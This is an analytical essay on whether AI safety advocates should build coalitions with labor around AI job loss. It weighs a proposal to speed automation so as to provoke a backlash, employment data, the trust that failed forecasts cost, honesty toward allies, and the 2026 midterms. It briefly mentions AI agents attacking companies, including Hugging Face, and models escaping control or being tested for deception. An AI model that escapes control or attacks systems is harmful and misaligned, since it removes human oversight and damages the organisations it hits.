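Cappelen and colleagues say that their proposal never involved causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally relevant sense. They would focus on what happens after an accident. A jobs campaigner could do the same by organizing people who have already been laid off and supporting wage insurance for them, though this might reduce the anger he could draw on. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post from within the AI safety movement, rejects even hoping for useful harm: "I will never hope for a disaster." The safety groups that signed the spring 2026 letter on workers' rights also did the opposite of what Sterri and Skjelbred suggest.

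### A plan that depends on secrecy

Sterri and Skjelbred see a practical problem with hurting workers in order to recruit them. People who have done nothing to prevent automation would find it hard to organize an uprising against it. They therefore describe a division of roles within the AI safety movement. Accelerationists would speed up automation and trigger a backlash, while coalition builders would unite with labor organizations and direct the anger toward a ban. In their journal article, they say it "remains an open question" whether the two groups could coordinate without the plan becoming public, which would defeat it.

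The accelerationists might also make little difference, because they would be few and AI companies already have strong incentives to sell automation as fast as they can. The accelerationists could have more effect by lobbying against worker protections, but a union could easily notice that.

Someone would also have to make sure that both groups did their part. Sterri and Skjelbred treat the safety movement as nearly a single agent that follows its strategy almost perfectly, which they acknowledge is an idealization. The real movement includes people like McCoy, who wants alliances with workers and would presumably refuse to undermine them. If the accelerationists succeeded and the coalition builders failed, the result would be faster automation, weaker protection for workers and no ban.

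### Disorder, and danger that comes first

Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that mass unemployment could itself make a catastrophe more likely, but they argue against slowing automation down. They say that it's hard to build a coalition before workers feel threatened, and that a ban on deployment would postpone the shock and make it worse.

Neither answer applies to better unemployment insurance, which would let automation continue but make people less desperate. The proposal's only objection to such measures is that they might prevent mobilization, so it accepts some avoidable disorder to keep people angry. It calls for enough automation to set off "labour's alarm bells" without chaos or authoritarian rule, but no campaigner controls the pace of layoffs closely enough to stop them at that point.

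The plan also fails if AI becomes dangerous before it causes mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred rely on their argument about investors to rule this out. But they also note that businesses have been slow to use AI even though current models can partly substitute for a lot of knowledge work, and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 38% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of extremely difficult questions. They take this as a sign that there is room to speed up automation. It also suggests that AI's abilities are advancing faster than layoffs, which supports the objection. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had attacked a company, but according to Voth, large-scale job losses still hadn't happened.

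Faster automation could also make a ban harder to win. Cappelen and colleagues warn of points of no return, after which an economy depends on AI too heavily to give it up. This is a bigger problem for a ban on using AI than for a ban on research, which would let a hospital keep a model it already relies on. But a hospital that wanted the next version would still have a reason to oppose a research ban. Cappelen and colleagues don't know whether this dependence would outweigh the extra public support that unrest might bring.

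### Whether workers would unite

Dockworkers offer the best evidence that unions can coordinate across borders against automation. In November 2025 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), an American union with 85,000 members, helped organize a conference in Lisbon. Barakat reports in *Global Maritime Alliance launches action against port automation* that people from more than 60 countries took part and that unions pledged joint strikes. The Maritime Executive's *Unions form global alliance to oppose port automation* reports that the unions would fight any automation that eliminates jobs.

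These workers nearly meet Voth's conditions, because they do similar work and similar machines threaten their jobs. But pledging to strike is much easier than striking, and their pledge is aimed at automation in ports. To support a research ban, they would have to strike over the AI systems being trained at a laboratory in San Francisco.

Other workers would lose income from such a ban. AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) cites estimates that data centers provide at least 40% of the hours worked by members of central Ohio's building trades council, and at least half of those worked by an electricians' local around Washington, D.C. If a research ban halved data center construction, the Washington electricians would lose at least a quarter of their work. A boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than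 200.

Faster automation could widen this division. As companies replaced more office workers with AI, they would need more data centers, which would mean more work for the electricians. Some workers would therefore prosper during the rapid shock that Sterri and Skjelbred expect to unite workers as victims of the same crisis. Arria notes that the electricians' union already gives its members a suggested social media post against bans on data center construction.

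Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that construction unions could use their position to demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits. The unions have leverage because AI companies need data centers. But they would be negotiating the terms on which AI gets built, and they would have little to gain by stopping it.

National rivalry makes a global ban harder still. According to AP, building trades unions repeat the argument that the United States is in a critical race with China. Cappelen and colleagues point out that unrest in Europe might lead to a European ban without affecting American or Chinese policy, and that countries without a ban could expect faster growth. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that unemployment would rise everywhere, or that workers in countries where it rose more slowly would see it coming. *Will there be warning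 shots?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses doubt that a big shock would make the world act sensibly. It gives the response to COVID, which was also a fast, external and worldwide shock, as a likelier model.

Sterri himself has explained why mass unemployment might leave workers too weak to win anything. In his blog post *AI and the Transition Paradox*, he applies the bargaining-power argument to history. He argues that ordinary people won democracy and welfare states largely because they could stop production, and that they lose this power as AI replaces them. Workers might also blame immigrants or foreign powers instead of AI.

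A crude formula illustrates the problem. Suppose that anger rises in proportion to *d*, the share of workers who have lost their jobs, and that the power to strike falls in proportion to it:

**political pressure = *d* × (1 − *d*)**

At 10% unemployment the pressure is 0.09. It peaks at 0.25 when half the workforce is unemployed, then falls to 0.09 at 90%. The absolute values have no meaning, but their rise and fall shows why waiting for more layoffs eventually weakens a labor movement.

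Workers could avoid this trap by acting while they still have jobs, and Sterri and Skjelbred say that rational expectations of automation might be enough to mobilize them. If so, nobody would need to suffer first, and campaigners would have no reason to speed up automation or oppose wage insurance. They could warn people instead, although warnings didn't increase support for limits on automation in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

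## What happens to trust when forecasts fail or motives are hidden

A warning about jobs is a forecast that people can check against what happens to them and their friends. So far, young people are losing ground in some office jobs, but there is no general wave of layoffs. Economists disagree about whether AI is causing even the young people's difficulties.

### What has happened to jobs

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll records of ADP, a company that handles wages for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms, which employed 3.5 to 5 million people in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about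 4% in the most exposed group. They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If each side had started with 1,000 young workers, the more exposed side would now have 890, which is 19% fewer than the 1,100 on the other. That 19% gap made headlines in August 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mostly because employers hired fewer of them, rather than because they dismissed more.

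A campaigner who turns this 19% gap into "AI has destroyed 19% of entry-level jobs" is wrong even if AI caused the whole gap. The actual fall was 11%, and some of those people may be working elsewhere. Suppose there were 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations and 1,000 in less exposed ones, and 100 moved from the first group to the second. The groups would then have 900 and 1,100 workers, a gap of 18%, even though nobody was out of work.

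*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the researchers' summary of their study, says they can't yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it's larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

The main rival explanation is remote work. A manager who rarely sees a new graduate will find it harder to train and supervise her, so he may prefer to hire somebody with experience. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out in *The Broken Ladder* that the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and janitors near the bottom, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of remote work.

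They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they looked at AI and remote work separately, each seemed to explain a large drop in the share of new hires who were junior. When they put both into the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors.

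The economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. A New York Fed paper, *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), estimates that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap remains when they control for remote work. They also found that employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people use it as an aid. Remote work can't easily explain that pattern. Their finding that only young workers suffered supports their case much less, because remote work should also hurt beginners most. But the gap grew by four points in the year to June 2026, long after offices had emptied, and Lambert and Schindler's data stop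 in 2025. AI and remote work may well both contribute to the gap, and AI's share may be growing.

In the newest study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to measure unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Summer is the right time to look because unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher then. They found no spike compared with the previous four summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

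Their result is compatible with the 19% gap, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a bank teller isn't unemployed. An effect could also be too small for a household survey to detect. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that its findings "do not rule out larger effects in the future".

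A campaigner can therefore say that young people are finding it harder to enter some occupations where AI does much of the work, and that AI may be part of the reason, but most campaigners make much stronger claims.

### The forecasts campaigners quote

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. The forecast runs until May 2030, so it hasn't failed, but nothing in the payroll data resembles it yet. Fairlie and Wu report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei's chief rival, has said he expected more displacement by now.

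They also quote Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock. Fink worried that 2026 graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years, even without a recession. Just one summer later, the figures they report do not support that fear.

Senator Bernie Sanders began his campaign on AI with a figure of nearly 100 million American jobs, which has a weaker basis than either of these warnings. His office used ChatGPT to produce it. Committee staff took 15,638 tasks from a federal database covering 774 occupations and asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate how fully technology could automate each task within ten years, on a four-point scale from not at all to completely. They calculated a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones. Then they converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the number of people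 in the occupation, and added up the results to get 97 million.

The weakest step is inferring job losses from the share of tasks that software could do. The model's ratings imply that 64% of accountants, or nearly a million people, would lose their jobs. But if software could do 64% of the work at a firm with 100 accountants, the firm might keep 36 of them, or it might cut its fees, attract more clients and keep all 100. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how much more customers buy when the price falls. The staff's method leaves this out. It also relies on a language model's guess about the next ten years, which isn't evidence in the way a survey of employers or a workplace trial would be.

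The staff disclose their method in the report, and write that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the figure represents one potential future. But few people who hear "100 million jobs" at a rally will also hear the caveat.

The report is a good model for campaigners in one respect. It warns workers about losing their jobs and then proposes measures that would help them, including a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on automation, and worker-elected seats on company boards. None of the nine measures in its summary concerns catastrophic risk. If the forecast is far too high, a shorter working week may still be a good idea, so Sanders would have less to take back than someone who had used the forecast to argue for a ban on superintelligence.

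### If job losses stay small

Suppose a campaigner tells an accountant in 2026 that AI will take her job by 2030, and that the companies responsible are also building something that could kill everyone. In 2030, she and most of her friends still have their jobs. She has good reason to trust him less, and she can't check his other claim.

Suppose she begins by thinking it equally likely that he's a good forecaster, whose predictions come true 80% of the time, or a poor one, whose predictions come true 40% of the time. If 100 campaigners like him each made one prediction, 10 of the 50 good forecasters and 30 of the 50 poor ones would be wrong. After one failure, the chance that he's a good forecaster therefore drops from 50% to 10 in 40, or 25%. She should now give his next prediction a 50% chance of coming true, down from 60%.

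That is a fairly small change, and even this may be too much if skill at predicting employment has little to do with understanding dangerous AI. But people don't usually do this calculation, and many would simply stop listening. Someone who warns of extinction also can't regain trust by being right later, as a weather forecaster can, because nobody would survive to credit him.

The damage also depends on how he connected the two claims. If he said that the same reckless companies cause both dangers, slow automation doesn't weaken his case against them much. If he said that layoffs were a sign that dangerous AI was close, their absence counts directly against his warning. It would also have given people reason to doubt him at the wrong time, since no wave of layoffs came before the attack on Hugging Face.

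Labor's allies have already begun to criticize the forecasts of 2025. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) says that predictions of mass job destruction were everywhere that year except in academic economics. The institute argues that technology executives spread these predictions and that companies in other sectors used them to justify layoffs while the whole economy was slowing. If that is right, a campaigner who repeats the executives' forecasts may be helping employers excuse ordinary cost-cutting and pointing workers to the wrong cause of unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

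Nobody knows how people react when a forecast of this kind fails. If Menon and Zhang can still reach the people who read their forecast for 2026, they could test whether those people now trust warnings about AI less than the group that never saw a date.

### If many jobs disappear but catastrophe isn't close

Now suppose the campaigner is right about jobs. By 2030 unemployment is 15%, the accountant is out of work, and she remembers his warning. She's likely to take his next one seriously. But tests of the most capable models show that they're still nowhere near able to escape human control or help an amateur build a biological weapon.

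This future does more damage to the credibility of someone who presented mass layoffs as the last stage before catastrophe. With each year that people lose their jobs and nothing worse happens, his warnings become less believable. The accountant may decide that the talk of extinction was advertising for very powerful software. If dangerous systems do arrive in 2040, she will have had ten years to get used to ignoring his warnings.

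A campaigner who relied on Kulveit et al. is in a better position, because he told the worker that the catastrophe was the loss of workers' power, and he can say that it has begun. But he then has to help her recover some of that power. If all he can offer is a law on testing models, she'll reasonably ask what it would do for her.

He could protect himself in both futures by separating the two forecasts at the start, since either job loss or catastrophe could happen without the other. He could also say what evidence would change his mind about each. For jobs, that might be the hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, and for catastrophe it should be something like test results on deception and escape. The speech would be weaker, because one story about an advancing danger is easier to remember than two forecasts with different evidence, but he wouldn't have to explain in 2030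 why the story went wrong.

### Three speakers at a union meeting

Even if every forecast comes true, a campaigner can lose people's trust by misleading them about why he's there or what he's asking for. Suppose Maria, Tom and Helen each address the accountant's colleagues, and all three want support for a bill that would require developers to test models above a compute threshold.

Maria is worried about both job loss and extinction, and says that extinction worries her more. She tells the meeting that the bill won't protect them from layoffs, and that she'd support it even if their jobs were completely safe. She says she also supports wage insurance, and explains how it would help. Some of her listeners lose interest. The others know what she wants and can predict fairly well what she'll do. She could still mislead them about the facts, for instance by quoting the 97 million figure as though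 it came from a study of employers.

Tom fears extinction and doesn't think much about employment, but he has heard that jobs are a more popular topic. He talks accurately about layoffs for 20 minutes and says, truthfully, that the bill would make AI companies more accountable. His listeners go home falsely believing that he came because he was worried about their jobs.

This matters when Tom has to make a choice. If senators offered to pass wage insurance on the condition that its supporters drop the testing requirement, the accountant would expect Tom to accept, but Tom would refuse. If they offered testing without wage insurance, he would take the deal and move on to his next campaign. His allies would feel cheated even though he never lied to them.

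Tom also misleads people who weren't at the meeting. If he collects 5,000 signatures and tells a senator that 5,000 workers want action on dangerous AI, the senator may think they fear a catastrophe, when most of them want to keep their jobs. A donor who funds the campaign because she wants to spread concern about extinction could make the same mistake.

Tom's motives matter more when he asks for an alliance than when he only asks people to judge a bill. Mixed motives are common in politics, nobody expects a lobbyist to list his private worries in order, and a bill does the same thing whatever its supporters believe. But allies have to rely on what Tom will do later, when the bill has changed and they aren't in the room.

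He also has to assume that nobody will find out. Sherman is more open than Tom because he intends to bring the conversation round to extinction, but an industry group could still read his remark about "side roads" to a hall of worried parents in Ohio. The parents might then doubt the next person who warns them about layoffs, even someone from their own union.

Helen tells people at the meeting that the compute threshold will save their jobs. This is false, because employers can still replace them with models that comply with the law. She may be mistaken rather than dishonest, if she fears only for jobs and has misunderstood the bill. Even then, the accountant may put off retraining because she believes the law protects her, or her union may decide not to bargain for severance pay.

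Helen's claim does more direct harm to workers than Tom's concealment does, and it's easier to expose. The first layoffs after the law passes will show that she was wrong, while his concealment could last for years.

### The case for saying it plainly

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks that people like Tom are making a mistake even when judged by their own goals. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 essay on the website of his institute, MIRI, he urges people who fear AI to say what they believe "loudly and often". His examples concern officials and draft laws rather than workers. He describes a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might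 wipe out humanity, with the process starting in as little as three years.

Soares argues that listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so if he seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, they'll treat the belief as shameful. He also thinks "people can often tell when you're being fishy," such as when a proposal doesn't fit the danger behind it. He asks why the supporters of SB 1047 were proposing annual reports if they really expected everyone to die. He had advised the bill's drafters to say much more clearly that AI threatened extinction. When politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance later attacked AI regulation, they talked about losing to China and about rules that protect big companies from competition. Soares concluded that they had never understood the bill as an attempt to prevent extinction.

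That description understates the bill, which would also have restricted the release of dangerous models. But the argument applies even more strongly to Tom. Biological weapons and annual safety reports are at least related to catastrophe. Tom believes humanity may die but talks only about accountants' jobs, so the gap between what he thinks and what he says is much larger.

The evidence that frankness works is encouraging but thin. Before publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. Soares admits that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and that famous strangers seldom replied. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would do so publicly. People who agree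 to read a book about extinction also differ from people who come to a union meeting about layoffs.

Soares also concedes that SB 1047 doesn't settle the question. Someone who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson from the veto, that a slightly milder version might have become law. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* make similar objections. One asks who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stricter, and thinks it's obviously false that people in politics should always present an issue exactly as they see it.

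Another commenter agrees that nobody should sound ashamed of a belief, but isn't convinced that people should always share it. He also points out that people can speak plainly without claiming that everybody will die. Someone who sees a real but uncertain danger can say so just as confidently. A campaigner who thinks the chance of extinction is 25% would mislead the accountant by speaking with the certainty of Soares's book title.

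Soares himself agrees that it's usually helpful and kind to consider what the other person already believes. A speaker who wants to begin with jobs can build on that. A doctor normally asks about a patient's sore knee before mentioning a more serious blood test result, and the patient has no reason to feel deceived. She would have reason to if the doctor talked only about her knee while getting her to sign a consent form for heart surgery.

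So Tom could open with layoffs if he cares enough about them to do some work on them, and if he tells people about his greater fear before asking for their signatures, money or votes. The script that Engagious tested would meet the second condition, because it moved from jobs to catastrophe before it came to policy. A video series about automation that ended with a petition to ban superintelligence might not, because some followers would think they were signing something about work.

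## Whether jobs push catastrophic risk off the agenda

A campaigner who uses job loss to build support for preventing an AI catastrophe can be honest about his motives and still fail to get protection against one. Suppose a coalition has 100,000 active members, of whom 80,000 joined because of jobs and 20,000 because they fear a catastrophe. A senator writes them a bill that funds wage insurance and lets the government keep dangerous models off the market. AI companies offer to stop fighting the bill if she drops the provision on dangerous models. She agrees and the bill passes. The 80,000 now have what they joined for, and the senator can truthfully tell voters that she has acted on AI.

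The other 20,000 aren't obviously worse off, because without the coalition she might never have written the second part. The deal hurts them if Congress is willing to pass only so many AI laws, since a law on jobs then makes one on dangerous models less likely. It also hurts them if the jobs measure itself makes a catastrophe more likely.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, described how concern about jobs could push catastrophic risk off the agenda in a summer 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. If unemployment reached 10%, he expects politicians would pause the deployment of AI but not its development, because voters would be upset that AI was everywhere rather than that it was improving. Laboratories could then keep their best models in-house and use them to build better ones. The pause would protect jobs, but the scenarios that frighten Leicht most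 involve models used only inside companies being stolen or escaping control. Sterri and Skjelbred oppose a ban on workplace AI for a similar reason.

### Three ways to handle a debate about jobs

Leicht first described the problem in February 2025, just after OpenAI released agents that could do some junior office work. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, he predicted that jobs could come to dominate AI policy. People notice when they or their friends lose work, job security affects how they vote, and politicians of every party are used to promising jobs. He had already seen signs of this at the White House launch of Stargate, a $500 billion computing project, where executives predicted enormous changes to science and productivity but reporters repeatedly asked about employment.

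He saw three options for AI safety advocates, all of them risky:

- **Side with threatened workers.** Advocates did this when they sought SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047. They could benefit from a backlash against AI, but officials who favor the technology would be less willing to listen to them.
- **Side with the technologists in power.** Many safety advocates think AI could make the world much better, so they have something in common with President Trump's technology supporters. But if voters turned on those supporters, the next government might reject the safety advocates too.
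- **Stay out of it.** Advocates would offer technical proposals to both parties. But a slowdown or a treaty is politically expensive, and few politicians would pay for it unless it served a cause their voters cared about. A few groups that took sides could also make all the others look partisan.

Leicht didn't choose among them. His forecast that jobs would crowd out other subjects hasn't been fairly tested, because he assumed AI would visibly displace workers, and that hasn't happened on a large scale. The risk of extinction made headlines in September 2026, and layoffs didn't contribute to that coverage.

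### The case against a popular movement

By September 2025 some advocates wanted to build a mass movement, and Leicht argued against it in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. He thought such a movement would lose control of its message and damage the credibility of AI safety experts.

Leicht argues that a movement needs a simple demand its members can repeat for years, as the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union had. AI safety advocates have to keep changing theirs as the technology changes, and he says a movement built around a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP would already have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and show their members that fewer people are dying, but nobody can show that the risk of extinction has fallen. Leicht therefore expects members to drift toward causes with more visible victories, such as fighting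 big technology companies. He also expects politicians to find it easy to satisfy a vague demand for "AI regulation" with measures that do nothing about catastrophe.

*AI populism's warning shots* (2026), an essay based partly on visits to Washington that spring, supports the claim about drift. It reports that every established interest group was rushing to produce an AI plan, and concludes that AI had become a justification for policies people already wanted. Its examples include Sanders, who wanted single-payer health care, and the Pentagon, which wanted more control over private companies.

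However, a month after Leicht's essay, the Future of Life Institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence. That demand is nearly as simple as the demand to leave the European Union, and it doesn't depend on a threshold measured in FLOP. People could march for a ban even if lawyers spent years arguing about what counts as superintelligence.

Leicht worries about credibility partly because of how politicians read public opinion. Politicians care about activists mainly because those activists may represent many more voters. Suppose a senator gets 5,000 phone calls and assumes that each caller speaks for 20 voters, or 100,000 in total. If she learns that a donor paid organizers to arrange the calls, she may count only 5,000. Leicht thinks the Senate voted 99–1 against blocking state AI laws because senators believed that the opposition to the block was genuine. Leicht also thinks a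 funded movement would have given supporters of the block an easy reply.

He also expected the public to judge AI safety researchers by the movement's worst moments, and it has had some bad ones. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the right reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He later said he regretted the language. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Transformer reports that the man police arrested had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack.

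Both cases were about extinction, so they are a poor argument against campaigning on jobs. But more ordinary concerns can lead to violence too. The same month, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data center woke to 13 gunshots and found a note at his door reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

Leicht accepts some campaigns about work. He would prefer a number of narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular stake in AI, and names labor and artists' copyright as possible subjects. His example to follow is Encode, which paired its work as a youth organization with legislation on child sexual abuse material. A group of accountants, for example, could ask for wage insurance and separately support a bill on testing models. Leicht sees it as an advantage that the public wouldn't identify such groups as mainly about AI safety. But if safety donors had founded them, the groups would be open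 to the same charge of manufactured support, and their members would have reason to feel misled.

### How Leicht expected the parties to divide

Leicht's forecast about the parties comes from another essay, *AI & Jobs: Enter Populism?*, written soon after the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. He expected Democrats to campaign against AI over job losses. They already criticized large companies, and more of their voters were young, urban office workers, whose jobs AI threatens most. Republicans depended on technology donors and were governing during the AI boom, so few people would believe them if they turned against AI. He thought they might instead promise that AI would create blue-collar jobs in construction, and treat job losses as a problem for professionals in Democratic cities.

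If he was right, fear of job loss would give one party a reason to regulate AI and the other a reason to resist regulation. A safety group allied with the first party would find it hard to get the second to listen. This matters most for a law that has to survive changes of government, such as a ban on superintelligence.

### McCoy's reply

McCoy called objections like Leicht's "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" he sees among AI safety advocates. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that have organized will shape the result. If safety advocates don't take part, he said, their concerns "will be left out."

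Leicht largely accepts the first half of this. He told ChinaTalk that, after the midterms, neither party would dare to face another election having done nothing about AI. The disagreement is over whether people with a less popular demand are safer inside a big coalition.

McCoy has a good case in the example of the senator. If the 20,000 don't join, the senator writes a bill about wages and nobody has to trade anything away. If they do join, they may at least get their measure into the draft, and they can threaten to oppose the bill if she removes it. The strength of that threat depends on what they contribute. She could ignore 20,000 people who had only signed a petition, but not if they had made half the phone calls or persuaded a few Republican senators to support her.

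McCoy doesn't explain how to stop the other 80,000 from accepting the companies' offer. One way would be for unions and safety groups to promise in advance to oppose any bill that helped one side by dropping the other's main demand. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* is much weaker than such a promise, because its signatories agree only with the spirit of its principles.

### A movement against concentrated power

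McCoy sees job loss as a symptom of unaccountable power, which suggests forming the coalition around who controls AI. Such a coalition might be harder to buy off, because wage insurance would satisfy someone who fears for her income but would leave the same executives in charge.

Some evidence suggests that voters think this way. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said after the midterms that voters felt the world was moving faster and was "less and less in their control", and weren't angry about one specific thing AI was doing (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). *AI populism's warning shots* similarly explains the fights over data centers as people with no say over AI using whatever leverage they have.

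But politicians can also answer an objection to concentrated power without making AI safer. They could break the largest AI company into three, which would spread power but add two competitors to the race. Or they could take a public stake in the companies, an idea Leicht dislikes because it would give the government a financial reason to make sure they prospered. Such a coalition would protect people from catastrophe only if it also demanded public control over which models companies may train.

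Its members might also disagree about whether AI is powerful. Some critics of technology billionaires regard AI as a scam. They may vote to regulate it anyway, as Conover's support for SB 1047 suggests, but they have little reason to insist on tests for loss of control when negotiating a deal.

### Keeping to one cause

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, recommends a narrower approach. Its example is an astronomer who warns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth, then spends her spare time posting about zoning, which leads people to doubt her warning. The essay distinguishes politics that the mission requires, such as rules on computing power and treaties, from "hobby politics", which it says makes the movement less credible to people who don't already agree with it.

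The essay draws its warning from climate change, where campaigners had a universal message, but the industries they threatened spent heavily to make the subject look left-wing, and activists reinforced that impression by taking positions on many other causes. The essay therefore recommends that safety organizations be formally nonpartisan, that their spokespeople keep quiet about unrelated causes, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties.

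One commenter objected that nearly half of the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action, so the environment never simply became a left-wing cause. Another argued that avoiding the left had already done harm, because safety-minded people who might have learned from it to distrust commercial motives went to work for AI companies instead. The author replied that Republicans held power and that several of them, including Hawley and Senator Marsha Blackburn, were seriously worried about AI.

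The essay never discusses job loss, and how its rule applies to the issue depends on what a person fears. Its two goals are that humanity doesn't die and isn't "fully disempowered". For someone who accepts Kulveit et al.'s argument, keeping people in work directly serves the second goal. For someone who fears only a sudden takeover, wage insurance is a second cause, though supporting it to win an ally differs from posting about zoning for fun.

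### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI's role in the result is disputed. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI ranked last among the factors that drove people's votes, at 1%.

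Both figures can be true, because a woman who voted mainly on food prices could call data centers a major factor when a pollster asks about them, then name prices when asked what decided her vote. Neither figure separates fear for jobs from anger about electricity bills, and neither measures concern about extinction.

Data centers were also on the ballot directly in 41 local contests, more than half of them in Ohio, and opponents won 40. Leicht feared politicians would dismiss phone calls as the work of paid organizers, but they can't easily do that with these votes. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said the buildings represent voters' fear of "being replaced by AI", along with rising energy prices. His group wants stricter rules on AI, so he has an interest in reading the results that way. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups did call data centers "soulless"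 places where "nobody actually works", but some also wondered whether the centers would be used for surveillance.

Leicht was right that Democrats would run against the AI industry and that Republicans would struggle to distance themselves from Trump. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the center of AI development, announced a halt to data center permits but still lost. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* relays a Reuters report that Democrats who campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia.

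But Leicht had expected the fight to be about jobs, and thought the construction boom might give Republicans a winning story. The boom became a burden to them instead. Voters were also less divided than politicians. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted to restrict data centers. The election may therefore push Republicans toward regulation, which would make the issue less partisan.

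A few winners combined local or economic concerns with more radical demands. William Lawrence of Michigan built his campaign on opposition to local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Casar, Sanders's partner on the superintelligence ban, said the new House majority must protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). These victories show that a candidate can make such an appeal and win in a very good year for Democrats, but not that the appeal gained any votes.

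### What happened to the bills

The Hawley–Blumenthal risk evaluation bill includes both labor markets and loss of control in one testing program. Most other measures address only one of these concerns.

| Measure | Covers work | Covers catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal risk evaluation bill | Yes | Yes | Not enacted |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium | Yes | Yes | Not enacted |
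| Warner–Hawley layoff reporting bill | Yes | No | Not enacted |
| California's 2024 digital replica laws | Yes, for performers | No | Signed |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | No | Yes | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | No | Yes | Signed |
| California's "robot-bosses" bill (2025) | Yes | No | Vetoed |

Newsom's decisions in 2024 seemed to put workers' demands ahead of catastrophic risk, as safety advocates fear, but a year later he did the reverse, signing SB 53 and vetoing the unions' bill on firing. SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, so safety advocates still got less than they had first asked for. California's record doesn't suggest that workers' demands consistently displace demands about catastrophic risk.

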